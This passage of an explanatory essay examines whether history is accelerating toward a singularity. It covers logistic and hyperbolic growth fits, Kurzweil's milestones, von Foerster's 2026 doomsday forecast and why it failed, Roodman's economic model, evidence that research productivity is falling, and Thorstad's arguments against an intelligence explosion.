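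A logistic curve that starts at 1, initially grows at 3 per cent a year and has a ceiling of 1,000 is at 1.35 after 10 years. An exponential curve with the same starting value and growth rate is also at 1.35. After 100 years the logistic curve is at 19.7 and the exponential is at 20.1. The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling in year 230, and by year 300 it is at 890 while the exponential is above 8,000. If the ceiling were 10,000, the logistic curve would be at 20.0 in year 100 instead of 19.7. It is therefore very hard to tell from early data where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

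The opposite mistake is to see a ceiling where there is none, or to put it too low. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of the technology, to the number of notable AI systems since the 1950s. They concluded that the current wave was moving fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough. But the number of systems doesn't measure their abilities, and those of the best systems have improved even faster since 2024. A sum of logistic curves also cannot show whether another curve is about to begin. If each new curve rises ten times higher than the last and takes just as long, the total grows exponentially. If each takes half as long as the last instead, the total reaches infinity at a finite date.

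### What infinity means in a formula

In the third loop of the table, T passes a million around year 250, 10 billion in year 300 and 100 billion billion in year 330. If something, perhaps a lack of energy or raw materials, stops T at a million, the formula fails more than 80 years before the date when it predicts that T becomes infinite. If the limit is a billion, it fails about 42 years before that date. We can't tell from the formula how early it will fail.

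Some writers think the date of infinity is still meaningful. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who accept that singularities are idealisations but think they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) are more doubtful. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, they point out that their growth models leave out whatever would cause a slowdown, so the date of infinity has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow. This seems right, since a model without resource limits cannot show when resources will run out.

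Bellina and colleagues add that the infinity may come from how a model treats time. They model innovation as the combination of existing things. If time is continuous, the number of things becomes infinite at a finite date. If time advances in steps, the number still grows explosively but stays finite at every step. A fixed delay prevents infinity for much the same reason. Real inventors need time to make each invention, so the version with steps is probably closer to the truth.

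A hyperbolic trend can still matter. Roodman suggests reading a projected infinity as a direction. Output won't become infinite, but it might increase enormously, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. A process that followed the third curve only until year 250 would still have multiplied its tools a millionfold.

### Kurzweil's milestones

The most famous picture of history speeding up is a chart in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

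The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic scales, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He was right about the chart, because its horizontal axis measures years before the present, so the intervals shrink to zero at the present whenever the chart is drawn. For the same reason, the chart cannot support a forecast for 2045.

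Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly added that an exponential curve on ordinary axes seems to turn vertical wherever the chart ends. This is a good objection to treating the steep part of an exponential as a special moment, but it does not apply to true hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at one definite date regardless of where the chart ends. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

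The physicist Theodore Modis compiled 28 of the milestones that Kurzweil used, and he reads them as the first half of a logistic curve. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains that he drew the list from thirteen sources and grouped nearby events into clusters. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so a short wait before the next one means a large increase in complexity per year. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results, measuring time by milestone number instead of calendar date. The two curves fit about equally well, except at the last point, which the exponential puts too high.

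The two curves give very different forecasts. The exponential predicts five more milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with the gaps halving so that infinitely many would have arrived by about 2022. The logistic predicts the next in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis says that nothing as important as the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy has appeared since the 1990s, and concludes that change is now at its peak and will soon slow.

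The exponential has plainly failed, because the infinitely many milestones it implies have not occurred. The case for the logistic is much weaker than the case against the exponential, because it depends heavily on the last few gaps between milestones. On Modis's dates, the cluster of modern physics, radio and cars came 123 years after the industrial revolution, the next cluster came 50 years later, and the Internet came 45 years after that. The last gap would have to be much shorter to fit the exponential. But the cluster before the Internet combines the Second World War, the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and Sputnik. Counting the transistor and DNA separately would give shorter gaps and perhaps no slowdown. The fitted curve also puts its halfway point exactly at the final milestone, where the data constrain the ceiling least. Modis suggests that achievements in AI and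 robotics might form part of the milestone he forecasts for 2033, so rapid progress in AI before then would not necessarily count against his forecast.

For nearly the same list, Bellina and colleagues give a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2029. Their curve for a similar list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov reaches infinity in 2027. They print almost the same ages as Modis but count back from 2020, while he counts back from 2000, so the Internet moves from 1995 to 2015. The twenty-year shift is negligible for events as old as the Cambrian explosion but large for the last few points, which largely determine when the curve reaches infinity.

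The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a more basic problem in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He listed events from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer, with the time remaining until 2040 halving at each step. He then advised readers to be skeptical of the list, since he was born in 1963 and would like to be alive for the singularity. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noted that Europeans began printing books around 1444, reached America 48 years later, and started the Reformation 24 years after that. This historian would have extended the pattern and expected history to converge in 1540.

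Schmidhuber suspects that such lists reflect how people remember. Individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to the last ten years as to the twenty before those and the forty before those. A history book with one chapter for each of these periods would seem to show events accelerating towards its publication date, even if important things had happened at a constant rate. Taking the list from thirteen sources does not remove this bias if all thirteen were written in the same century. Figures for population or economic output avoid this particular problem, because nobody has to decide which events were important.

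## Two thousand years of growth and the forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is the longest numerical record of the loop between tools and minds. People invent ways to produce more food, the food supports more people, and more people invent more. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a formula to that record. The best known, Heinz von Foerster, was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has now passed, so we can compare the forecast with what happened.

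### People against nature

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and are easier for predators to find. This assumption gives the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted the assumption for creatures that communicate too poorly to cooperate. They argued that creatures that communicate well can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be more versatile, in which case the growth rate rises as the population grows. They thought the growth of cities and mass communication showed that humans were building such a coalition.

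They made the percentage growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and let the data determine k. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1/k, and it gives

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left before the formula reaches infinity and K is a constant.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" uses 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, excluding any that seemed to be copies of others. In the best fit, population becomes infinite at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, and the exponent k is 0.990, plus or minus 0.009. The curve typically differs from the estimates by about 7 per cent.

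Since k is almost 1, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. Dividing 179 billion by the number of years left approximates the formula, giving about 1.8 billion people a century before the forecast date and about 18 billion ten years before it.

Von Foerster's group said that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. So they knew that the formula worked only for a limited stretch of the past, and presumably the same is true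 of the future.

### The birthday and the "peoplo-stat"

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that an error of five and a half years either way was too large to support so precise a date. The date does match the formula's decimal, since 0.87 of the way through a year is mid-November. But Roodman suspects that the team chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the formula around it, because fitting everything at once would have been hard in the age of the slide rule.

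It is harder to say how serious the rest of the paper was. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. Von Foerster defended the paper vigorously in *Science*, and once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was itself a joke.

Shortly before 13 November 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall published a retrospective in *Science*, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credited Birchenall with recognising the model's originality, early success and failure, but thought he had missed the humour. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says that von Foerster wanted to show that past trends are a hopeless guide to systems that adapt, and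 that people should deal with population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

The paper partly supports Rocha. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 this would have required cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Von Foerster's group listed methods others had suggested, such as heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned emigration into space, but regretted that nobody who left could have a permit to return.

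MacEachern asks whether they were thinking of birth control or coercion, and the paper does not specify which. Von Foerster privately replied with sympathy to a woman in Nova Scotia who wanted the law to let women decide how many children to have.

Other passages read like an ordinary forecast. The paper expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and it claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years. Even if the date was a joke, the formula can still be a fair test of the idea, because it used real population estimates and later figures could prove it wrong.

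### How long the formula held

In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) gives the years when the population reached two, four and eight billion. The United Nations dated five billion to 1987 and six billion to 1999. The table compares these figures with the formula's values for the middle of each year.

| Year | Actual population | Population in the formula | Yearly growth in the formula |
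|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.0% |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 42 billion | 23% |

The forecast did well for more than thirty years, and if anything it was too low. *Papers on World Population*, by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, lists articles in *Science* that returned to it, including his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula became less accurate from around 1993. For November 2025 it gave 179 billion people. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the actual population at around 8.3 billion a month before the forecast date.

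But population growth had stopped following the formula long before the 1990s. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. The formula required it to keep rising. After reaching four billion in 1974, the population should have doubled in 26 years, but it took 48, exactly as long as the previous doubling.

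The total stayed close to the formula for so long because it had started slightly above the curve, and because a change in the growth rate takes decades to make much difference to the total. In 1987 the total still fit the forecast very well, even though the growth rate had started to fall about twenty years earlier, so anyone checking only the total would have missed the change.

### The link that broke

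In von Foerster's loop, people produce better technology, and better technology produces more people. The second step failed. According to Hart, women had about five children on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now, while the birth rate has fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year. The peoplo-stat was supposed to make almost exactly these cuts, but nobody built one. Some governments pushed for smaller families, China's most forcefully, but birth rates also fell in countries that applied no such pressure. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

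Better tools may have contributed to that choice. Roodman's theoretical model includes an explanation from the economist Oded Galor, who argues that improving technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. If Galor is right, technology first increased the population and later slowed its growth, without any shortage of food or space. A model with a fixed rule for how people respond to technology could not have predicted that change.

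We can infer little from the failure about the other half of the loop, since more people may still have more ideas. If machines could do research, extra output might again fund more researchers without anyone having more children. The economy can also keep growing while population growth slows, because output per person can rise.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, gave von Foerster's coalition an economic mechanism in 1993. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone else can use the idea once it exists. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. If A is the level of technology, its percentage growth rate is proportional to the population:

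(dA/dt)/A = g·N

where g measures how inventive each person is. Land is limited, so doubling the number of workers does not double output. Write output as A·N^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Kremer followed the economist Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises until output per person, A·N^(θ−1), is down to what people need to live and replace themselves. If output per person stays at that level, N must be proportional to A^(1/(1−θ)), and population therefore grows at the rate

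(dN/dt)/N = g·N/(1−θ)

This is von Foerster's law with k equal to 1. If θ is two-thirds, for example, population grows three times as fast as technology.

Kremer tested the law on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 from the data up to 1960, which makes growth accelerate even faster than in von Foerster's fit. As separate evidence, Kremer compared regions that rising seas had isolated. The seas that cut off Tasmania also separated the Americas, Australia and some smaller islands from Europe, Asia and Africa. His model predicts that technology should then advance fastest where there was the most land and therefore the most people. By 1500 the largest landmass did have the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia, while the people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died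 out.

That is a good match, but there are only a few regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for instance, also had many more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The assumption that income stays near subsistence is reasonable for most of history, but incomes rose far above subsistence in the two centuries with the best data.

### Economic output with random shocks

Roodman, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the hyperbolic law to the value of everything the world produces. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated departures from it as errors. Because a plague or a lucky invention can also change what happens afterwards, Roodman added random shocks at every moment and let each one affect all later growth. His model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

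Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This means that each doubling of output raises its percentage growth rate by nearly half. Most historical figures fall close to the middle of the range that the model predicts from earlier figures. In half of the simulated futures, output becomes infinite by 2047. If the model is right, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

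Roodman's date changes little when all the early figures are adjusted according to their uncertainty. Lowering them moves it to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. The share of simulated histories that take off depends heavily on the starting date. Nearly all do in the preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BCE, but only about 2 per cent do in a version that starts a million years ago. When Roodman fitted the model to population, the median year of infinity was 2175, about 150 years after von Foerster's date.

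The model does worst on output per person. When it is fitted to that series, the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. This fits poorly with the idea that the loop now works mainly through better-equipped people, because output per person is the closer measure of what tools do for each person. Roodman warns that the model suits this series less well, since growth in output per person also depends on population, which the model leaves out.

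Recent growth is also slower and steadier than the model predicts. Since 1960, each new figure for total output has been lower in the predicted range than the one before. Roodman thinks the steadiness needs explaining more than the acceleration does, because in his larger models steady growth needs a cause outside the loop. Population growth is a plausible cause, but in the United States it fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Roodman thinks the steady period might be a temporary departure from the longer trend, though it covers most of the time for which there are good figures.

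### One long acceleration or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to show a long acceleration. Without those data, he thought, the main thing left to explain is a single large rise in growth around the industrial revolution. Growth before that might have been roughly constant, or it might have varied irregularly below some upper limit.

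Most of Roodman's early figures for output are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person. He assumed 400 dollars a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Income estimates exist for only a few later dates before 1500, and between those dates he assumed that income rose and fell with population. The population estimates are also uncertain, by plus or minus 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 25 per cent for 1700, according to the database he used for their margins of error. Researchers have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades, so agreement between the figures is weak evidence that they are right.

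This makes von Foerster's typical error of 7 per cent less impressive. If nobody knows the population in the year 1 to within 50 per cent, a curve that comes within 7 per cent of the estimates is partly matching the way historians fill gaps. Roodman's check, which moves all the early figures up or down together, helps only a little because it keeps them on a smooth path, and Garfinkel worries that the true path may have had a different shape.

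Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that the population curve changed shape. He plotted 1 divided by the population against time. If growth is hyperbolic with k equal to 1, this plot is a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The points from 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030.

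Population estimates for years before about 1700 follow a different path. Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then slightly faster than exponential growth that would have reached infinity only in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. If the earlier pattern had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

If he is right, von Foerster's formula worked mainly because of the few centuries before 1960. It is also hard to see how Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have predicted the date to within 110 years when the trend of her time pointed to 3130.

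Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. Burning fuel added the carbon dioxide, but this correlation doesn't show how much the fuel contributed to population growth. If it contributed a lot, the fastest part of the acceleration relied on a stock of energy that people found rather than made.

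After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko fits them with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The slowdown is real, but the forecast seems very unlikely. The United Nations already puts the population at around 8.3 billion, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which he says run slightly lower. The fall would also require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year. He predicts it because his equation makes the decline mirror the rise, which cannot be tested with data from before the peak. Hart cites a much more conventional projection, in which population peaks at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

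In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as three eras of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each new era than in the one before. Hanson cautiously suggested that a fourth era might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. Unlike a single hyperbolic curve, his model allows for steady growth within an era. But three eras give only two jumps in the growth rate, which is very little evidence for predicting the size or date of a third.

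Roodman accepted much of Garfinkel's criticism. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one in ten chance of output as high as 1820's, and he agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, possibly all of them in the past. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output, which means a B of 1, when any B above 0 leads to infinite output. He also argued that critics who favor separate episodes should state a statistical model of them, including how its errors behave, because otherwise nobody can tell which account fits better.

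He also pointed out that jumps do not rule out a singularity. If Hanson's next era doubled output in days, another might follow soon after and double it in seconds.

Roodman is right that B need not be 1, and he has written down a model that others can test. But Garfinkel can show without a rival model that the early figures cannot distinguish a smooth acceleration from a long, slow period followed by one jump. The break Yakovenko finds around 1700 favours the jump, though he relies on the same kind of early estimates and also finds mild acceleration before the break.

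### What a good fit can show

A close fit does not determine the date of infinity, because a change in the exponent can make up for a change in the date. Yakovenko describes how Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with three possible dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three gave a decent fit, with the exponent k at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

Fitting a model to past growth may not show that growth is heading for infinity. Kremer adapted his model from one that the economist Ronald Lee published in 1988. In both models, people improve technology, which in turn supports people. Roodman explains that Lee's equations give double-exponential growth, which is finite at every date, but Kremer wrote the relationships differently, so his equations allow growth to reach infinity. There are no data near the date when that would happen, so the forecast there depends heavily on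 the choice of equation.

Roodman's preferred series gives a median date of 2031 for reaching infinity if the data stop in 2000, and 2047 if they run to 2019. The nineteen extra years of data made the date sixteen years later, so it was almost as far away in 2019 as it had been in 2000.

Economic growth has sped up enormously over the long run. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings perhaps took thousands of years. No single exponential curve can describe this speedup, whether it came smoothly or in jumps. Two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries are therefore a poor reason to assume that growth can never speed up again.

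But a curve for total population or output combines every link in the loop, so the total can still look right after one link has changed. This happened to von Foerster's formula between the 1960s and the 1990s. A better test is to measure the links separately, including how much new technology a given amount of research produces.

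## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Economists define research productivity as the growth in technology per unit of research effort. If it stays constant, the same number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate indefinitely. If it falls, the loop between tools and minds slows down unless research effort keeps increasing. Measuring research productivity is therefore the most direct test of the claim that the gain from each round of the loop does not shrink too fast.

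### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the percentage growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it. This number is research spending divided by the typical pay of a graduate. If graduates earn 100,000 dollars, a company that spends 100 million on research counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

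Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35 per cent a year, held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. The estimated increase in researchers ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how broadly the research is counted.

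Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in most other places they looked.

| What researchers improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
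| Deaths from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| The whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Research productivity did not always fall. For cotton, it rose by 1.3 per cent a year if crop protection counts as part of the research. For cancer, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. In 1985 each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one year.

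Research productivity across the whole economy halved about every 13 years. It should have stayed steady if research were getting harder only within each technology while people kept finding new ones, as they did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the extra researchers may all have worked on improving old kinds of product while a constant number kept inventing new kinds at the old rate, but they think this unlikely.

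These figures already include the help that researchers get from better tools. A chip designer in 2014 had software and workstations that nobody had in 1971. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research from What's New Under the Sun, explains that in many growth models, improving equipment lets a constant number of researchers sustain a constant growth rate. That did not happen in chip design, where the loop between tools and designers is as tight as anywhere.

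Bloom and colleagues describe the decline with an equation. Let A be the level of technology, S the effective number of researchers, c a constant, and d a measure of how quickly research gets harder:

(dA/dt)/A = c·S·A^(−d)

They estimate d at 0.2 for chips and above 3 for the whole economy. Doubling chip density therefore lowers research productivity by about 13 per cent, while doubling the economy's efficiency, meaning its output from given labour and capital, lowers it by almost 90 per cent. If S is fixed, any d above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall as technology improves, so the loop stays below the threshold for a runaway.

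One objection is that researchers now pursue other goals. Some crop scientists, for example, work on drought resistance, which does not raise yields in a wet year. What's New Under the Sun answers that the share of corn research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent to explain the figures.

Another objection is that constant percentage growth is too strict a standard. A cook who invents one recipe a year increases a stock of ten recipes by 10 per cent and a stock of a hundred by 1 per cent, even though recipes have become no harder to invent. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't support the case for a runaway, because adding a fixed amount every year is much slower than exponential growth.

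The same review reports that research productivity also fell outside the United States, by a similar amount among German firms and more steeply among Chinese firms. Results for Japanese industries were mixed, and research productivity in German information services was higher in 2006–2015 than in the previous ten years.

### Ideas or growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth. If regulation or weak competition slows growth, their measure falls even when researchers have as many good ideas as before. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas separately from growth by matching patents to US firms of every size from 1977 to 2021.

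Patents per dollar of research rose among firms as a whole but fell among firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent typically got about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the mid-2010s. Patents remained as closely linked to growth in sales per worker as before, which suggests that firms were not just patenting more trivial things. The decline was in the part of growth that patents do not predict.

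This is good evidence that corporate researchers have not run out of things to patent. But patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues accept, and a patent speeds up the loop only if it leads to better tools. In their data too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. One explanation they offer is that firms now gain less from one another's ideas.

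Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) suggest another explanation in *The rising returns to R&D*. They found that American manufacturers got more out of extra research than they used to, but their rivals' research had also improved and made each innovation obsolete sooner. A rival's better product is still progress, but society gains only the difference between the new product and the one it replaces.

### The burden of knowledge

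The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, proposed that past discoveries can make invention harder, because people have to learn what others have found before they can add to a field. As knowledge accumulates, they can study for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest, which leaves each of them less able to invent alone.

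Jones tested this on records of individual inventors. Over time, inventors made their first invention at a later age, specialised more and worked in larger teams. Inventors in fields with more to learn also specialised more and worked in larger teams, but age at first invention hardly differed between fields. In Jones's model, this is because people in fields with more to learn narrow their expertise instead of studying longer than others.

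In "Age and Great Invention" (2010), Jones found that Nobel prize winners and great inventors did their most famous work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

Trends like these could have other causes. For example, teams might have grown because email and cheap flights made it easier to work together. The collapse of the Soviet Union was a better test because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of unfamiliar work, far more in some subfields than in others. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis (2016) found that mathematicians in the subfields where Soviet work was strongest then collaborated and specialised more, compared with those in other subfields. This suggests that more knowledge does lead to larger teams and more specialised researchers.

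The burden matters for the loop because the same tools that extend people's minds also add to what the next generation must learn. Writing, for example, preserves discoveries that students then have to study. New tools and theories can also lighten the load. Teenagers now learn in a year or two the calculus that Newton's generation struggled to invent. But Jones's evidence suggests that the load has grown faster than people have found ways to lighten it.

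It is harder to say how much of the fall in research productivity this explains. A researcher who starts six years late in a forty-year career loses 15 per cent of it, which is small compared with a halving of productivity every 13 years. Narrow expertise and the work of coordinating large teams may reduce productivity much more, but nobody can measure those effects from researchers' birth dates.

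### The dispute over disruptive science

Another line of evidence uses citations to ask whether discoveries still change the direction of research. According to The Economist, Michael Park and his colleagues analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in 2023 and concluded that both had become far less "disruptive" since the 1950s. They used an index that sorts later works into three groups:

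D = (Ni − Nj)/(Ni + Nj + Nk)

Ni is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, Nj the number that cite both, and Nk the number that cite only its references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. D is close to 1 for a paper that makes its predecessors unnecessary and below 0 for one that builds on them.

Vincent Holst and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel noticed that when a database lists no references for a paper, any citation gives that paper a perfect score of 1, because Nj and Nk are both zero. Most such papers did have references that the database had missed, and older papers were more likely to be affected. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), the first version of their critique, concluded that the problem had been overlooked partly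 because a software fault left nearly a million papers with the top score off a graph.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. In VUB's announcement, Vincent Ginis, who led the research, says that almost the entire decline disappears when the team corrects the errors. The critique's title is more cautious and says only that the faults "can partially drive" the decline. Ginis adds that the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

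Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk replied that they still found a large decline when they used the critics' own data and statistical model. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that they estimated the decline to be as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were not research. An earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), mentions the Captain Underpants books, which have no references because they are children's fiction.

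The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline, but the index has other problems. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls automatically as publications and citations increase. When authors cite more works, a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of a given paper's references, which raises Nj or Nk and lowers D. In later work on papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen's group found almost no trend after adjusting for this effect. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, objects that the steepest fall came before 1995.

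It is also unclear whether the index measures what people care about. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) tested several well-known versions against two standards and found that none met both. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that "disruption" is a vague term that readers interpret through their own assumptions, and cites evidence that scores do not match researchers' assessments of their own papers.

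Even if the decline in disruptiveness is real, it applies to the average paper or patent. Park's group says that breakthroughs still happen but form a shrinking share of a growing literature. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. If ten times as many papers contain the same number of breakthroughs, knowledge advances as fast as before, though it takes more research. That would fit the findings of Bloom and colleagues, but their measurements of chips and crops are much stronger evidence than the disputed disruption index.

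### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses falling research productivity to argue against Good's intelligence explosion, specifically versions in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

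The singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because it requires rapid growth to last while intelligence grows perhaps a thousandfold, and rapid growth often slows. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. The claim is less extraordinary to someone who thinks the economy has been accelerating for ten thousand years, although the historical evidence for this is disputed.

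**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Machines could hold far more knowledge than people, which would relieve the burden of knowledge that Jones describes, but Thorstad answers that the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents". He is right that the problems get harder, but output also depends on researchers' abilities and tools, so far more capable researchers may still discover more than their predecessors did when ideas were easier to find. Researchers also sometimes open new fields, where easier discoveries remain.

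**One bottleneck can limit the whole process.** If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. New hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations. But a tenfold gain is large, and engineers would then turn to the slow tenth. A bottleneck stops the process only if nobody can remove it or find a way around it, and solutions are easier to imagine for software than for a power station.

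Growth meets physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But a limit on one method is weak evidence of how far others can go. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a great deal of intelligence for very little power.

**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration that found exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

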